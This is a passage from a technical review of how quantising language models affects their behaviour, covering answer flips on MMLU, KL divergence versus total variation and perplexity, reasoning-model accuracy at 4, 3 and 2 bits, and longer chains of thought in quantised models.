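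Take 100 MMLU questions, of which the original gets 63.2 right and 36.8 wrong. Changing 5.0% of the right answers loses about 3.2 questions. Changing 13.2% of the wrong answers affects about 4.9 questions, and half of those, 2.4, become right. The net loss is 0.8 questions in 100, although 5.6 have flipped. Half is more than the one third that chance would give, probably because a model that picks a wrong option often has the right one in second place. Both effects are needed to get so close to balance:

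| Assumption | Lost | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers change as rarely as right ones (5.0%), and a third of them become right | 3.2 | 0.6 | −2.5 |
| Wrong answers change more often (13.2%), and a third of them become right | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| As measured: 13.2% change, and half of them become right | 3.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

The balance between gains and losses also depends on the original model's accuracy. Yi-34B got 74.9% of questions right, and the same scheme changed 4.5% of its answers from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. A model that scores 95% can gain at most five points, so gains and losses are less likely to nearly cancel on tests that current models have almost mastered.

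Two models with equal accuracy can get very different questions right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both score 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 20% to 60%. Of every 100 questions, the original Llama-2-70B got 63.2 right, and the quantised version got about 60 of those right too, which is close to the maximum possible overlap.

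Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned the margin argument into a formula. They studied reward models, which score candidate answers so that a program can pick the better one. Let $m$ be the difference between two candidates' scores in the original model, and suppose that quantisation adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The preference then flips with probability

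$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the margin equals $\sigma$, the probability is 16%, and at twice $\sigma$ it is about 2%. In their 4-bit reward models, 89% to 100% of flips had margins below $2\sigma$. One model had 60 decisions get worse and 59 get better.

The formula only roughly predicts the total flip rate. It overestimated the rate in all 30 reward-model settings, typically by 20% to 45%, and for one chat model acting as a judge it predicted 24% when the true figure was 38%. But it helps explain why larger models flip less, which Dutta's team had also found. The share of decisions with margins below $2\sigma$ fell from 25% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7% in one with 8 billion.

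### How much perplexity hides

Perplexity can hide changes through the same kind of cancellation. To demonstrate this, Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 left perplexity at 5.70 but raised KL divergence from zero to 1.86 nats. The share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61% to 43%.

Gains and losses on individual tokens can't mask that much of the change in real quantisation. If the tokens of a text followed the reference model's probabilities, token $i$ would occur with probability $p_i$ and contribute $\ln(p_i/q_i)$ to the rise in log perplexity, so the average rise would equal the KL divergence. The gains and losses would still partly cancel, but an average rise of 0.022 nats would remain in the earlier three-token example.

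Real text doesn't follow the model's probabilities exactly, so the rise in log-perplexity differs somewhat from the mean KL divergence. *llama perplexity*, a guide to llama.cpp's measuring tool, shows sample output for a Q4_K_M file whose log-perplexity is 0.0277 nats above the original's, only about a tenth less than its mean KL of 0.0313. In the noise demonstration, perplexity reflected none of the change, probably because the team did not rescale the noisy probabilities to add up to one, as a real model's always do, before calculating it.

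In practice, KL is more precise than the perplexity difference. In the same output, the statistical error on the perplexity difference is three times that on KL, because individual positions raise or lower perplexity by large amounts. This precision matters most when comparing nearly identical files.

### KL divergence, flips and longer answers

Across the combinations of model and scheme on MMLU, KL divergence and flips had a very high rank correlation of 0.981. But Dutta and colleagues computed KL on the answer options of the same questions, and their versions ranged from almost unchanged to heavily altered. The correlation may be weaker for KL on Wikipedia text, or among versions of similar quality. It also doesn't show that either distance measure predicts a loss of accuracy.

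*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) relates KL to changes in single tokens, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Within one model and one type of text, the share of positions at which the top token changes grows roughly as the square root of KL. This happens for the same reason as the fourfold rule, since doubling a small change in the logits doubles the number of top tokens that change but quadruples KL. The multiplier on the square root varies from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.04 nats could mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11% of top tokens changed.

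To find out whether flips matter in use, Dutta's team turned to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that a model answers at length. GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten. For Llama-2-70B, the results compare with MMLU as follows:

| Version | MMLU accuracy change (points) | MMLU flips | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | – | 7.43 |
| GPTQ 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.3% | 7.23 |
| bitsandbytes 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.3% | 7.06 |
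| SmoothQuant 8-bit | −0.24 | 3.7% | 7.00 |
| AWQ 4-bit | −0.76 | 4.1% | 6.94 |
| GPTQ 4-bit | −0.45 | 4.3% | 6.80 |
| bitsandbytes 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.7% | 7.02 |

The score falls as flips rise, except that the version with the most flips came third among the quantised ones. Every quantised version scored lower than the original, and the losses were larger on the second turn, where the score fell from 7.35 to as low as 6.39. Ranking the versions by MMLU accuracy would have produced a different order. But the scores are noisy because they come from 80 questions and one automatic judge, and the team gives no error bars. GPTQ at 8 bits lost 0.2 points even though it changed almost none of its MMLU answers. Two quantised versions of Llama-2-13B beat their original by about 0.3, which the team attributes to noise in GPT-4's marking.

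The researchers also read the answers and describe ten cases, chosen from about 30 with similar problems. In one, a follow-up question called for books from after 1980, and the 4-bit Llama-2-70B included books from 1954. The cases are convincing evidence that such failures happen, but they can't establish how often, because the researchers picked them for their problems and don't list answers that improved.

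### Whether a quantised model should imitate the original

Dutta and colleagues assume that a quantised model should behave like the original as well as match its score. They argue that people use quantised models as drop-in replacements, often for tasks that no benchmark covers, so a changed answer on a benchmark is a warning that other behaviour may have changed too. They concede that such a change may not lead to problems in practice.

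One difficulty is that even an unquantised model's answers can change between runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran Llama-3.1-8B with the same command and found that 1.3% of about 25,000 benchmark answers flipped. Different hardware or software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The cause is rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions.

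This noise is too small to explain most of the answers that change at 4 bits. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that choose from fixed lists of options. Restarting the server, or changing the software or batch size, changed at most 0.92% of decisions, while 4-bit quantisation changed 3.5% to 5.8%. 8-bit quantisation changed 0.9% to 2.1%, and the lower end of that range was hard to tell from noise. In one 4-bit version, 436 of 31,275 answers got worse and 430 got better, a net loss of six.

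A more serious objection from Kübler's team is that the number of flips doesn't show their direction. An FP8 (8-bit floating-point) version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 8.7% of answers without losing accuracy. Another version, which kept 16-bit weights but used FP8 for the attention calculation and its stored values, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. These percentages imply that the first version had about 1,100 flips in each direction, while in the second about 1,240 correct answers became wrong and 1,040 wrong answers became correct.

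Kübler and colleagues therefore propose testing whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. If quantisation does no net harm, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split as uneven as 1,240 to 1,040 would occur about twice in 100,000 trials. Under this test, some of the 2024 results also look less like level accuracy. The 4-bit Llama-2-70B from the worked example had about 790 flips on MMLU and a net loss of about 110 questions. The standard error is the square root of the number of flips, about 28, so the loss is nearly four standard errors. A loss of 0.8 points on a benchmark of this size is clear evidence of harm, although Dutta's team had called differences of up to two points negligible.

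Two compressed models can even be the same distance from the original and have opposite changes in accuracy. Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B made by different pruning methods, which set some weights to zero. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Pruning may do more varied damage than rounding, so quantised versions of one model might not differ as much, but the example shows that no general rule can convert distance to accuracy.

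Many changes also have no practical effect. When Shewale and colleagues used quantised reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the pick changed for 15% to 66% of problems, depending on the model and quantiser. The final answer changed for only 3% to 10%, because many of the solutions reached the same answer.

The premise is sound for people who need the original model's exact behaviour, such as those who have tested a product with it. It is also a reasonable precaution when nobody can check whether the answers are correct. For someone who wants correct solutions to reasoning problems, the difference between gains and losses matters more than their total. Nikolić and colleagues have since written a formula for a model's score in terms of these gains and losses.

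### Total variation as an alternative

In September 2026, Shahzeb Qamar and colleagues accepted the case for measuring distance, but in *Accuracy is Not Enough* they objected to KL because it is sensitive to near-zero probabilities. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, only about 1% of the total probability has moved, but the token's term in the KL sum is 0.092 nats, about the mean KL of the Q2_K_XL file of Qwen3.5.

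Their main alternative is total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It lies between 0 and 1, and in the three-token example it is 0.10. They also use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two models from the midpoint between them. The midpoint is never less than half of either probability, so no ratio in the sum can exceed two.

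Qamar and colleagues tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, at 16 bits and in five llama.cpp formats, which makes 120 runs. Total variation generally rose as the formats got smaller. It also separated two 4-bit formats with almost the same accuracy. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had a total variation of 0.055 in Q4_K and 0.221 in the older Q4_0. But they report no KL values, so the experiments don't test their complaint about KL. Nor does their total variation track flips from one model or benchmark to another:

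| Version and benchmark | Total variation | Flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B Q4_0, PIQA | 0.560 | 4.8% | 68.9% → 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Q2_K, CausalBench | 0.262 | 0% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B Q4_0, CausalBench | 0.030 | 78.5% | 53.7% → 48.9% |

CausalBench consists of yes-or-no questions about causes. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to every question before and after quantisation, so none of its answers flipped. Mistral-7B went from mostly "no" to almost always "yes", which reverses most answers but keeps accuracy near 50% if about half the correct answers are "yes". This is a second way for gains and losses to cancel, and it has little to do with narrow margins on hard questions. The measurement probably adds to the mismatch, because the team calculated total variation only for the first token after the prompt but chose each answer by the probability of its full text.

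Felicio provides better evidence for total variation by averaging it over every position in a text. The share of top tokens that changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. Felicio then took pairs of copies from different models and texts whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. Ranking by KL put 11% of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation. KL did worse mainly because a few positions with large divergences can dominate its average, to an extent that depends on the text. Within one model and one text, ranking by KL misordered only 0.2% of pairs, so someone choosing among files of a single model would gain little by switching to total variation.

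## Reasoning scores of the quantised DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of seven reasoning models on problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve. The 2024 study included no reasoning models, and most of its tests were multiple choice. Six of the seven models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four of them based on Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The seventh is QwQ-32B.

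AIME-120 is probably the hardest of the five benchmarks, with 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination of 2022 to 2025. MATH-500 mixes easy and hard mathematics, and GSM8K tests school arithmetic. GPQA-Diamond tests science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The models sampled their tokens at random, with a temperature of 0.6 that favours likelier tokens, so a second run would give somewhat different scores.

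### Scores at 4 and 3 bits

The table gives each model's average over the five benchmarks in per cent, with the change from the 16-bit original in brackets. Only the weights are quantised.

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | 47.4 (−1.4) | 46.6 (−2.1) | 32.1 (−16.6) | 38.1 (−10.7) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 62.2 (−1.1) | 63.9 (+0.6) | 56.5 (−6.8) | 58.8 (−4.5) |
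| R1-Qwen-14B | 71.9 | 69.9 (−1.9) | 70.3 (−1.6) | 66.6 (−5.3) | 69.1 (−2.8) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 74.5 | 73.7 (−0.8) | 72.7 (−1.8) | 71.3 (−3.2) | 69.7 (−4.8) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 59.7 | 56.3 (−3.4) | 58.1 (−1.6) | 46.3 (−13.4) | 32.7 (−27.0) |
| R1-Llama-70B | 74.1 | 71.5 (−2.6) | 70.8 (−3.3) | 66.9 (−7.2) | 64.8 (−9.3) |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | 76.5 (−1.6) | 77.9 (−0.1) | 72.8 (−5.2) | 75.8 (−2.2) |

The mean loss rises from 1.6 points at 4 bits to 8.5 at 3 bits, and the median loss rises from 1.6 to 6.0. Going from 4 bits to 3 therefore multiplies the loss by four or five, close to the fourfold rise in KL divergence expected from the variance argument. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the team did not measure KL.

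At 3 bits, GPTQ does better than AWQ on the three smaller Qwen models and on QwQ, and AWQ does better on the other three. The comparison between the two rounding methods is uneven, because the team calibrated GPTQ on the reasoning models' own solutions to mathematics problems and AWQ on the Pile, a general collection of text.

In a separate test on the 3-bit 1.5B model, the choice of calibration text changed which method scored higher. With Wikipedia text, AWQ averaged 32.8% and GPTQ 28.3%. With mathematical solutions, AWQ averaged 34.6% and GPTQ 38.1%. GPTQ was more sensitive to the choice of text than AWQ, as it had been with medical abstracts and emails.

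Quantising the activations and the attention cache (the values that a model stores for earlier tokens) is riskier at low precision. With the weights, activations and cache all at 8 bits, the best method kept every model within a point of its original score. With all three at 4 bits, the best method lowered the 32B Qwen model's score by 2.3 points and the 1.5B and 7B models' scores by more than 10 points each. *CodeQuant2* (2026) also reports large drops on AIME problems when existing methods quantise the weights and activations of newer Qwen3 reasoning models to 4 bits.

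Liu and colleagues show one failure in full, from a 32B model with weights and activations in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. The problem was to find an angle from the coordinates of three points. The quantised model followed the same plan as the original model, but it used −1 instead of −2 for one coordinate and got 126 degrees instead of 120. It repeated the wrong number when it double-checked its work.

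### How much of the loss is sampling noise

The team calls a loss "lossless" up to 1%, "fair" from 1% to 3%, and "risky" from 3%, measured in percentage points of accuracy. Of the table's 14 averages for 4-bit weights, three are lossless, nine are fair, and two are risky (Llama-8B under AWQ and Llama-70B under GPTQ), yet the abstract calls 4-bit weights lossless. The team judges each bit-width by its best method, but even then only three of the seven models lose no more than a point. Choosing the better of two noisy results also makes the loss look smaller than it is.

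For a benchmark of $n$ problems on which a model gets a share $p$ right, one run has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 120 problems and 40% accuracy, the standard error of one run's score is 4.5 percentage points, and that of the difference between two such runs is 6.3 points. These figures are calculated as if every problem were equally hard. In practice, a model solves some problems every time and others never, and two versions of a model are tested on the same problems, so the variation from run to run should be smaller.

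The paper does not give the number of runs, but the AIME scores in its April 2025 version appear to come from a single run. They are all whole numbers out of 120, and an average of three runs would be whole only about a third of the time. However, the project's code page lists three random seeds as the default (ruikangliu, 2025, *Quantized Reasoning Models*).

8-bit quantisation should do almost no harm, so the 8-bit results can be used to estimate the noise. The original 7B Qwen model scored 45.0% on AIME-120, and two 8-bit versions of it scored 40.0% and 50.8%. The team also made 17 versions of the six larger models with 8-bit weights, activations and cache. Their scores were sometimes above the original's and sometimes below, with a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 2.8 points on AIME and 0.8 points on the five-benchmark average.

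A single average can't reliably separate "lossless" from "fair", because the 1-point boundary between them is about the size of the noise. The 3-point boundary is more meaningful. But taken together, the 4-bit results do show a loss. Averaged over the two methods, all seven models score below their originals, which would happen by chance about once in 128 times. The best estimate of the loss is one or two points. The smaller models' 3-bit losses are far outside the noise.

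Individual benchmarks are harder to interpret. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-70B lost 11.7 points on AIME, which means it solved 14 fewer problems, and the AWQ version solved 8 fewer. By the formula above, a drop of 14 is a little under two standard errors. Kübler's team proposed a test that compares the problems lost with those gained, but it requires knowing which problems each version solved, and the tables give only totals.

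Other teams' results show the same broad pattern. Red Hat (2025), which sells software for running such models, tested quantised versions of the same distilled models, sampling repeatedly because the benchmarks were small and scores varied widely. Its 8-bit floating-point versions matched the originals' accuracy, and its 8-bit integer versions kept about 99% of it. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that aggressive quantisation reduced accuracy in mathematics, programming and science.

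### Whether harder tasks lose more

Liu and colleagues conclude that quantisation reduces accuracy most on hard tasks, with losses on AIME-120 up to four times those on GSM8K. Their table includes a larger gap of about six times, where the 7B Qwen model under 3-bit AWQ lost 15.0 points on AIME and 2.4 on GSM8K. They also found the trend within MATH-500, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. One version of the 14B model, with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, roughly matched the original overall but lost over 2 points at the hardest level. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), which tested small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, reports a similar pattern, with drops of up to 69.81% in its harder settings.

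In *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (IJCAI 2025), Lee, Park and colleagues found that harder tasks do not always lose the most accuracy under quantisation. They tested ordinary chat models, mostly from the Llama family, with 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 datasets. Under 4-bit AWQ, Llama-3.2-1B lost 15.4 points on GSM8K but only 2.6 on the much harder mathematics problems of Math-Lvl-5. They argue that quantisation magnifies the weaknesses a model already has.

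Much of this disagreement comes from measuring losses in percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 4.2% on Math-Lvl-5 before quantisation, so it could lose at most 4.2 points. A model that solves a problem nearly every time can get somewhat worse and still solve it. Accuracy falls fastest on problems that a model solves about half the time, much as flips occur where the margin between two answers is small.

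Odds, the number of right answers per wrong one, make the comparison fairer. Suppose quantisation halves a model's odds on every benchmark. A score of 95% then falls to 90.5%, a score of 50% to 33.3% and a score of 5% to 2.6%. The middle score loses 17 points and the others less than 5, although the damage is the same in each case. On this scale the results from the two studies look more alike:

| Model and version | Benchmark | Score (%) | Points lost | Odds multiplied by |
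|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, 3-bit AWQ | AIME-120 | 45.0 → 30.0 | 15.0 | 0.52 |
| | MATH-500 | 94.6 → 89.8 | 4.8 | 0.50 |
| | GSM8K | 91.4 → 89.0 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, 3-bit AWQ | AIME-120 | 21.7 → 3.3 | 18.3 | 0.12 |
| | MATH-500 | 84.4 → 48.8 | 35.6 | 0.18 |
| | GSM8K | 84.6 → 65.8 | 18.8 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 4-bit AWQ | GSM8K | 33.4 → 18.0 | 15.4 | 0.44 |
| | Math-Lvl-5 | 4.2 → 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
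| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ | GSM8K | 76.7 → 73.4 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| | Math-Lvl-5 | 11.7 → 10.0 | 1.7 | 0.84 |

The 7B model lost three times as many points on AIME as on MATH-500, but its odds of a correct answer halved on both. Llama-3.1-8B lost twice as many points on MATH-500 as on AIME, and its odds fell by the same proportion on both. The 1.5B model lost the most points on the benchmark of middle difficulty, because it scored only 21.7 on AIME before quantisation.

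Difficulty still seems to matter a little after this correction, since GSM8K has the smallest drop in odds for both reasoning models. One possible reason is answer length. Answers to AIME problems run to over 10,000 tokens, which gives rounding errors more chances to cause a mistake. These benchmarks can't separate length from difficulty, because harder problems also get longer answers.

The 2025 study's own results include a clear exception. Under 3-bit GPTQ, Llama-8B fell from 88.8% to 48.3% on GSM8K, a loss of 40.5 points, compared with 19.2 on AIME. Its odds of a correct answer also fell further on GSM8K. The model seems to have broken down generally, so that even school arithmetic became unreliable, and in that state a task's difficulty is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost.

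The idea of existing weaknesses is harder to test. If a weakness means a low score, it is nearly the same thing as difficulty for that model, and the lowest scores have the least room to fall. Some of the largest losses that Lee and colleagues report also can't come from the model's weaknesses, because other quantised versions of the same model don't share them:

- On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the 4-bit AWQ version of Llama-3.1-405B lost 28.7 points. The other three versions lost between 3 and 6.
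- On GPQA, an 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 16.5 to 2.8, while a 4-bit version from the same tool scored 14.0.

An 8-bit version should be closer to the original than a 4-bit one, so the second case suggests a faulty file or a problem in the test. Such failures are a reason to test the particular file one intends to use, since averages over many benchmarks can hide them.

### Model size, family and training

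Larger Qwen models lose less accuracy at 3 bits. The average loss is 13.6 points for the 1.5B model, 5.6 for the 7B and about 4 for the 14B and 32B. The 14B lost less than the 7B on MATH-500 even though both started at 94.6%, so the gap between them there isn't due to small models' lower starting scores, which could put more problems at the edge of their ability. 3-bit AWQ lowered the 7B to 89.8% and the 14B to 94.0%, while GPTQ gave 91.2% and 94.8%.

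Lee and colleagues also found that smaller models lost more accuracy with 4-bit AWQ. Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 5.7 points across six general benchmarks, while the 3B and 8B models lost a little under 2 and the 70B and 405B models lost almost nothing.

Larger models did not always lose less accuracy. R1-Llama-70B lost 7.2 and 9.3 points at 3 bits, more than the 7B Qwen model, and at 4 bits it lost more than the 1.5B model did. The 8B Llama also did much worse than the 7B Qwen, although both were trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 samples. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in the original training data and fine-tuning may explain this, but they did not test it. A rule such as "70B models are safe at 4 bits" may fail for a reasoning model even if it holds for a chat model from the same family on general questions.

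For a fixed amount of memory, a larger quantised model is usually still a better choice than a smaller unquantised one. A 3-bit 32B Qwen takes about 14.5 GB, roughly as much as the 7B model in 16 bits. On LiveCodeBench, the quantised 32B scored 51.9% and the unquantised 7B scored 35.5%. However, the larger model runs more slowly.

The study's weakest claim is that models trained by reinforcement learning are more fragile than distilled ones. The team speculates that distilled models have learned more general and stable ways of reasoning. The evidence is a comparison of QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, with the distilled R1-Qwen-32B. Under 3-bit AWQ, QwQ lost more, 15 points against 10 on AIME. Under 3-bit GPTQ the order reversed, with QwQ losing 0.8 points and the distilled model 4.2. Averaged over both methods and all five benchmarks, QwQ lost 3.7 points and the distilled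 model 4.0.

QwQ also lost less in the best 4-bit version with quantised activations and cache (0.8 against 2.3), though it lost more with several other methods. One pair of models, apparently with one run each, is too little evidence to compare two kinds of training, particularly when the result depends on the rounding method.

### Newer models and very low bit-widths

Tests from 2026 give similar results at 4 and 3 bits. *QUASAR* (2026) fine-tuned a model that averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME and HMMT, a student tournament, and then quantised it:

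| Bits | GPTQ average | AWQ average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.1 (−2.0) | 42.5 (−3.6) |
| 3 | 36.5 (−9.6) | 28.5 (−17.6) |
| 2 | 0.6 (−45.5) | 0.5 (−45.6) |

The losses at 4 and 3 bits are close to those of the 1.5B model in the 2025 study. *QUASAR* uses GPTQ and AWQ as baselines for its own training method, which left little incentive to tune them well. Even so, with both methods the model still works at 3 bits but is unusable at 2.

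Newer papers also do more to reduce noise in their scores. *Right On Q* (2026), which quantises Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to 3 and 2 bits, averages its full-precision and GPTQ scores over three seeds. *ThinkBit* (2026) averages 16 attempts at each AIME problem. If the attempts are independent, this cuts the standard deviation from sampling to a quarter of a single run's.

*ThinkBit* compares Qwen3 models stored at no more than 2.6 bits per parameter. Models compressed this far can still reason if they are trained further. The paper's best 8B model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 and 46.9% on AIME, compared with 83.7% and 24.4% for Ternary Bonsai, a rival whose weights take only three values. At 1.7B, *ThinkBit*'s model also led on MATH-500, 73.0% to 46.4%, but Ternary Bonsai kept more of its score on general tasks. Ranking heavily compressed models by general benchmarks may therefore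 not identify the one that reasons best.

The most striking recent scores come from far larger models. In November 2026, Unsloth published results for "1-bit" files of two of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. (The name understates the size. Unsloth's 1-bit file of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B is 6.2 GB, or about 1.8 bits per weight.) The benchmarks set long tasks in which a model writes code or uses other software:

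| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 1-bit | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.0% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| Automation Bench v1.0.6 | – | 51.5% |

The scores show that these files are usable, because a model that had broken down, like the 2-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions in *QUASAR*, could not complete so many long tasks. How much quantisation reduced accuracy is unclear, because Unsloth's text lists no full-precision scores beside them. The loss would be small if the original DeepSeek model scored 72% on Terminal-Bench in the same set-up, but if it scored 85%, the loss would be larger than any average loss from 4-bit weights alone in the 2025 study. Unsloth's headline claim of 10–15% higher accuracy compares its files with other quantised files of the same size, not with the original model.

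It is not safe to compare a quantised model's score with a full-precision score reported by the model's developer, because the two tests may differ. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that the design of a test can change the scores of the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The quantised and full-precision models need the same prompts, token limits and number of attempts, as well as the same tools and time limits for tasks that use software.

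Unsloth's older results for Gemma 3 27B do include the original 16-bit model, though on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. The original scored 71.5%, a 2-bit file (Q2_K_XL) 68.7% and a 1-bit file (IQ1_S) 41.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Without the original's score, readers could tell little from the 1-bit score about how much accuracy quantisation had removed.

*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, and a 2.51-bit version on AIME 2024 and three other reasoning datasets. The 2.51-bit version scored close to the original. Its size is one likely reason it scored well while the 2-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions in *QUASAR* failed. Another likely reason is that its makers gave different layers different precisions, while plain GPTQ and AWQ usually apply one bit-width to all the matrices they quantise. These results don't show how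 much each factor contributed, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, too few to rule out a loss of several points.

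## The 2026 study of longer reasoning in quantised models

Accuracy scores show how often a quantised model answers wrongly, but not how its reasoning went wrong. In June 2026 Lotfi and colleagues, four researchers at Meta, examined the models' chains of thought. They tested five of the seven models from the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, leaving out the 32B distilled Qwen and the 70B Llama, and used much the same benchmarks and quantisation settings.

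The most extreme result came from the smallest model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, with 3-bit AWQ weights. On MATH-500 its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of thought grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. One problem was to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The original model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The quantised model also reached 255, but then generated "Wait" and other possible meanings of "eight-digit". It repeated this several times and never finished.

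### Reasoning length at 4 and 3 bits

The table gives the average length over five benchmarks for each 16-bit model and the change after quantising its weights.

| Model | 16-bit (tokens) | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 11,248 | +16% | +10% | +149% | +34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 8,988 | +4% | +7% | +23% | +22% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 8,502 | −2% | −4% | +14% | −3% |
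| R1-Llama-8B | 9,551 | +4% | −1% | +5% | +33% |
| QwQ-32B | 9,947 | +5% | +2% | +6% | +3% |

The 1.5B model under 3-bit AWQ has by far the largest increase in reasoning length. The median increase at 3 bits is 18%, and the larger models barely change at 4 bits.

Across 28 quantised versions, including some with quantised activations, those that lost more accuracy also tended to reason for longer (the rank correlation between the changes in accuracy and reasoning length was −0.73). But the Llama model lost 14.5 points under 3-bit AWQ with only 5% more tokens, and the 14B Qwen lost 5.3 points under 3-bit GPTQ while its reasoning got slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't be the only way quantisation lowers accuracy.

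The 2025 study's results mostly agree with these, although Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that quantised models do not produce longer outputs, which is broader than their findings support. They found that output length stayed close to the original model's with 4-bit weights, and with weights, activations and cache all at 8 bits. Outputs grew longer with 3-bit weights, and with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, most of all in the 1.5B model. The two studies' results differ only for the 1.5B model with 4-bit weights, where the 2026 study found a modest increase.

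The token limit also restricts how much longer answers can get in a test. The 2025 study stopped every answer at 32,768 tokens, while the 3-bit 1.5B model averaged 38,800 on LiveCodeBench in the 2026 study. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) varied the limit for Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond. Raising it from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 improved the 16-bit model's accuracy. The 2-bit version's accuracy hardly changed, but its reasoning became much longer.

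Quantisation to 4 bits also lengthens reasoning in newer models. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, choosing the most likely token at each step. The better 4-bit methods made reasoning 4% to 14% longer on average. Plain rounding to 4 bits made it more than 40% longer, and the 3-bit versions made it 19% to 292% longer. The smallest increases are uncertain because each benchmark had at most 100 questions.

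In the 30B model, quantisation lengthened reasoning more on questions that the 16-bit original had answered correctly. Lian and colleagues suggest that the low-bit model needs extra steps to reach the same answer. Part of this may be a selection effect. The original's correct answers include those where its reasoning happened to go smoothly, so another attempt at the same questions would tend to be longer even without quantisation. The comparison also doesn't show whether the quantised model still got those questions right.

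Longer reasoning uses up the time that quantisation saves. On BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the 16-bit original took 285, although 4-bit weights typically made token generation 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

### Right answers that did not become final answers

Lotfi's team sorted the 1.5B model's wrong answers on MATH-500 into four groups. In a logical error, the plan is wrong from early on. In an arithmetic error, the plan is right but a calculation is wrong. "Overthinking" means the model reached the right answer at some point but did not give it as the final answer. The fourth group contains all other errors, such as badly formatted answers and invented conditions.

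The researchers labelled some errors by hand, adjusted GPT-5's prompt until its labels agreed with theirs more than 95% of the time, and then had it label the rest. They don't say how many errors they labelled by hand. Agreement might be somewhat lower on errors that weren't used to adjust the prompt.

| Version | Average tokens | Wrong answers (of 500) | Overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 5,156 | 72 | 19 (26%) |
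| 3-bit GPTQ | 6,813 | 142 | 39 (27%) |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 8,041 | 168 | 64 (38%) |
| 3-bit AWQ | 23,444 | 265 | 139 (52%) |

The 3-bit AWQ version made 193 more errors than the original, and overthinking accounts for 120 of them. Under GPTQ, overthinking errors doubled, but so did errors of every kind, so overthinking's share stayed at about a quarter. The paper's headline figure of 52% therefore applies only to one rounding method at one bit-width in one small model. On GSM8K, overthinking's share for the same AWQ version was about 41%.

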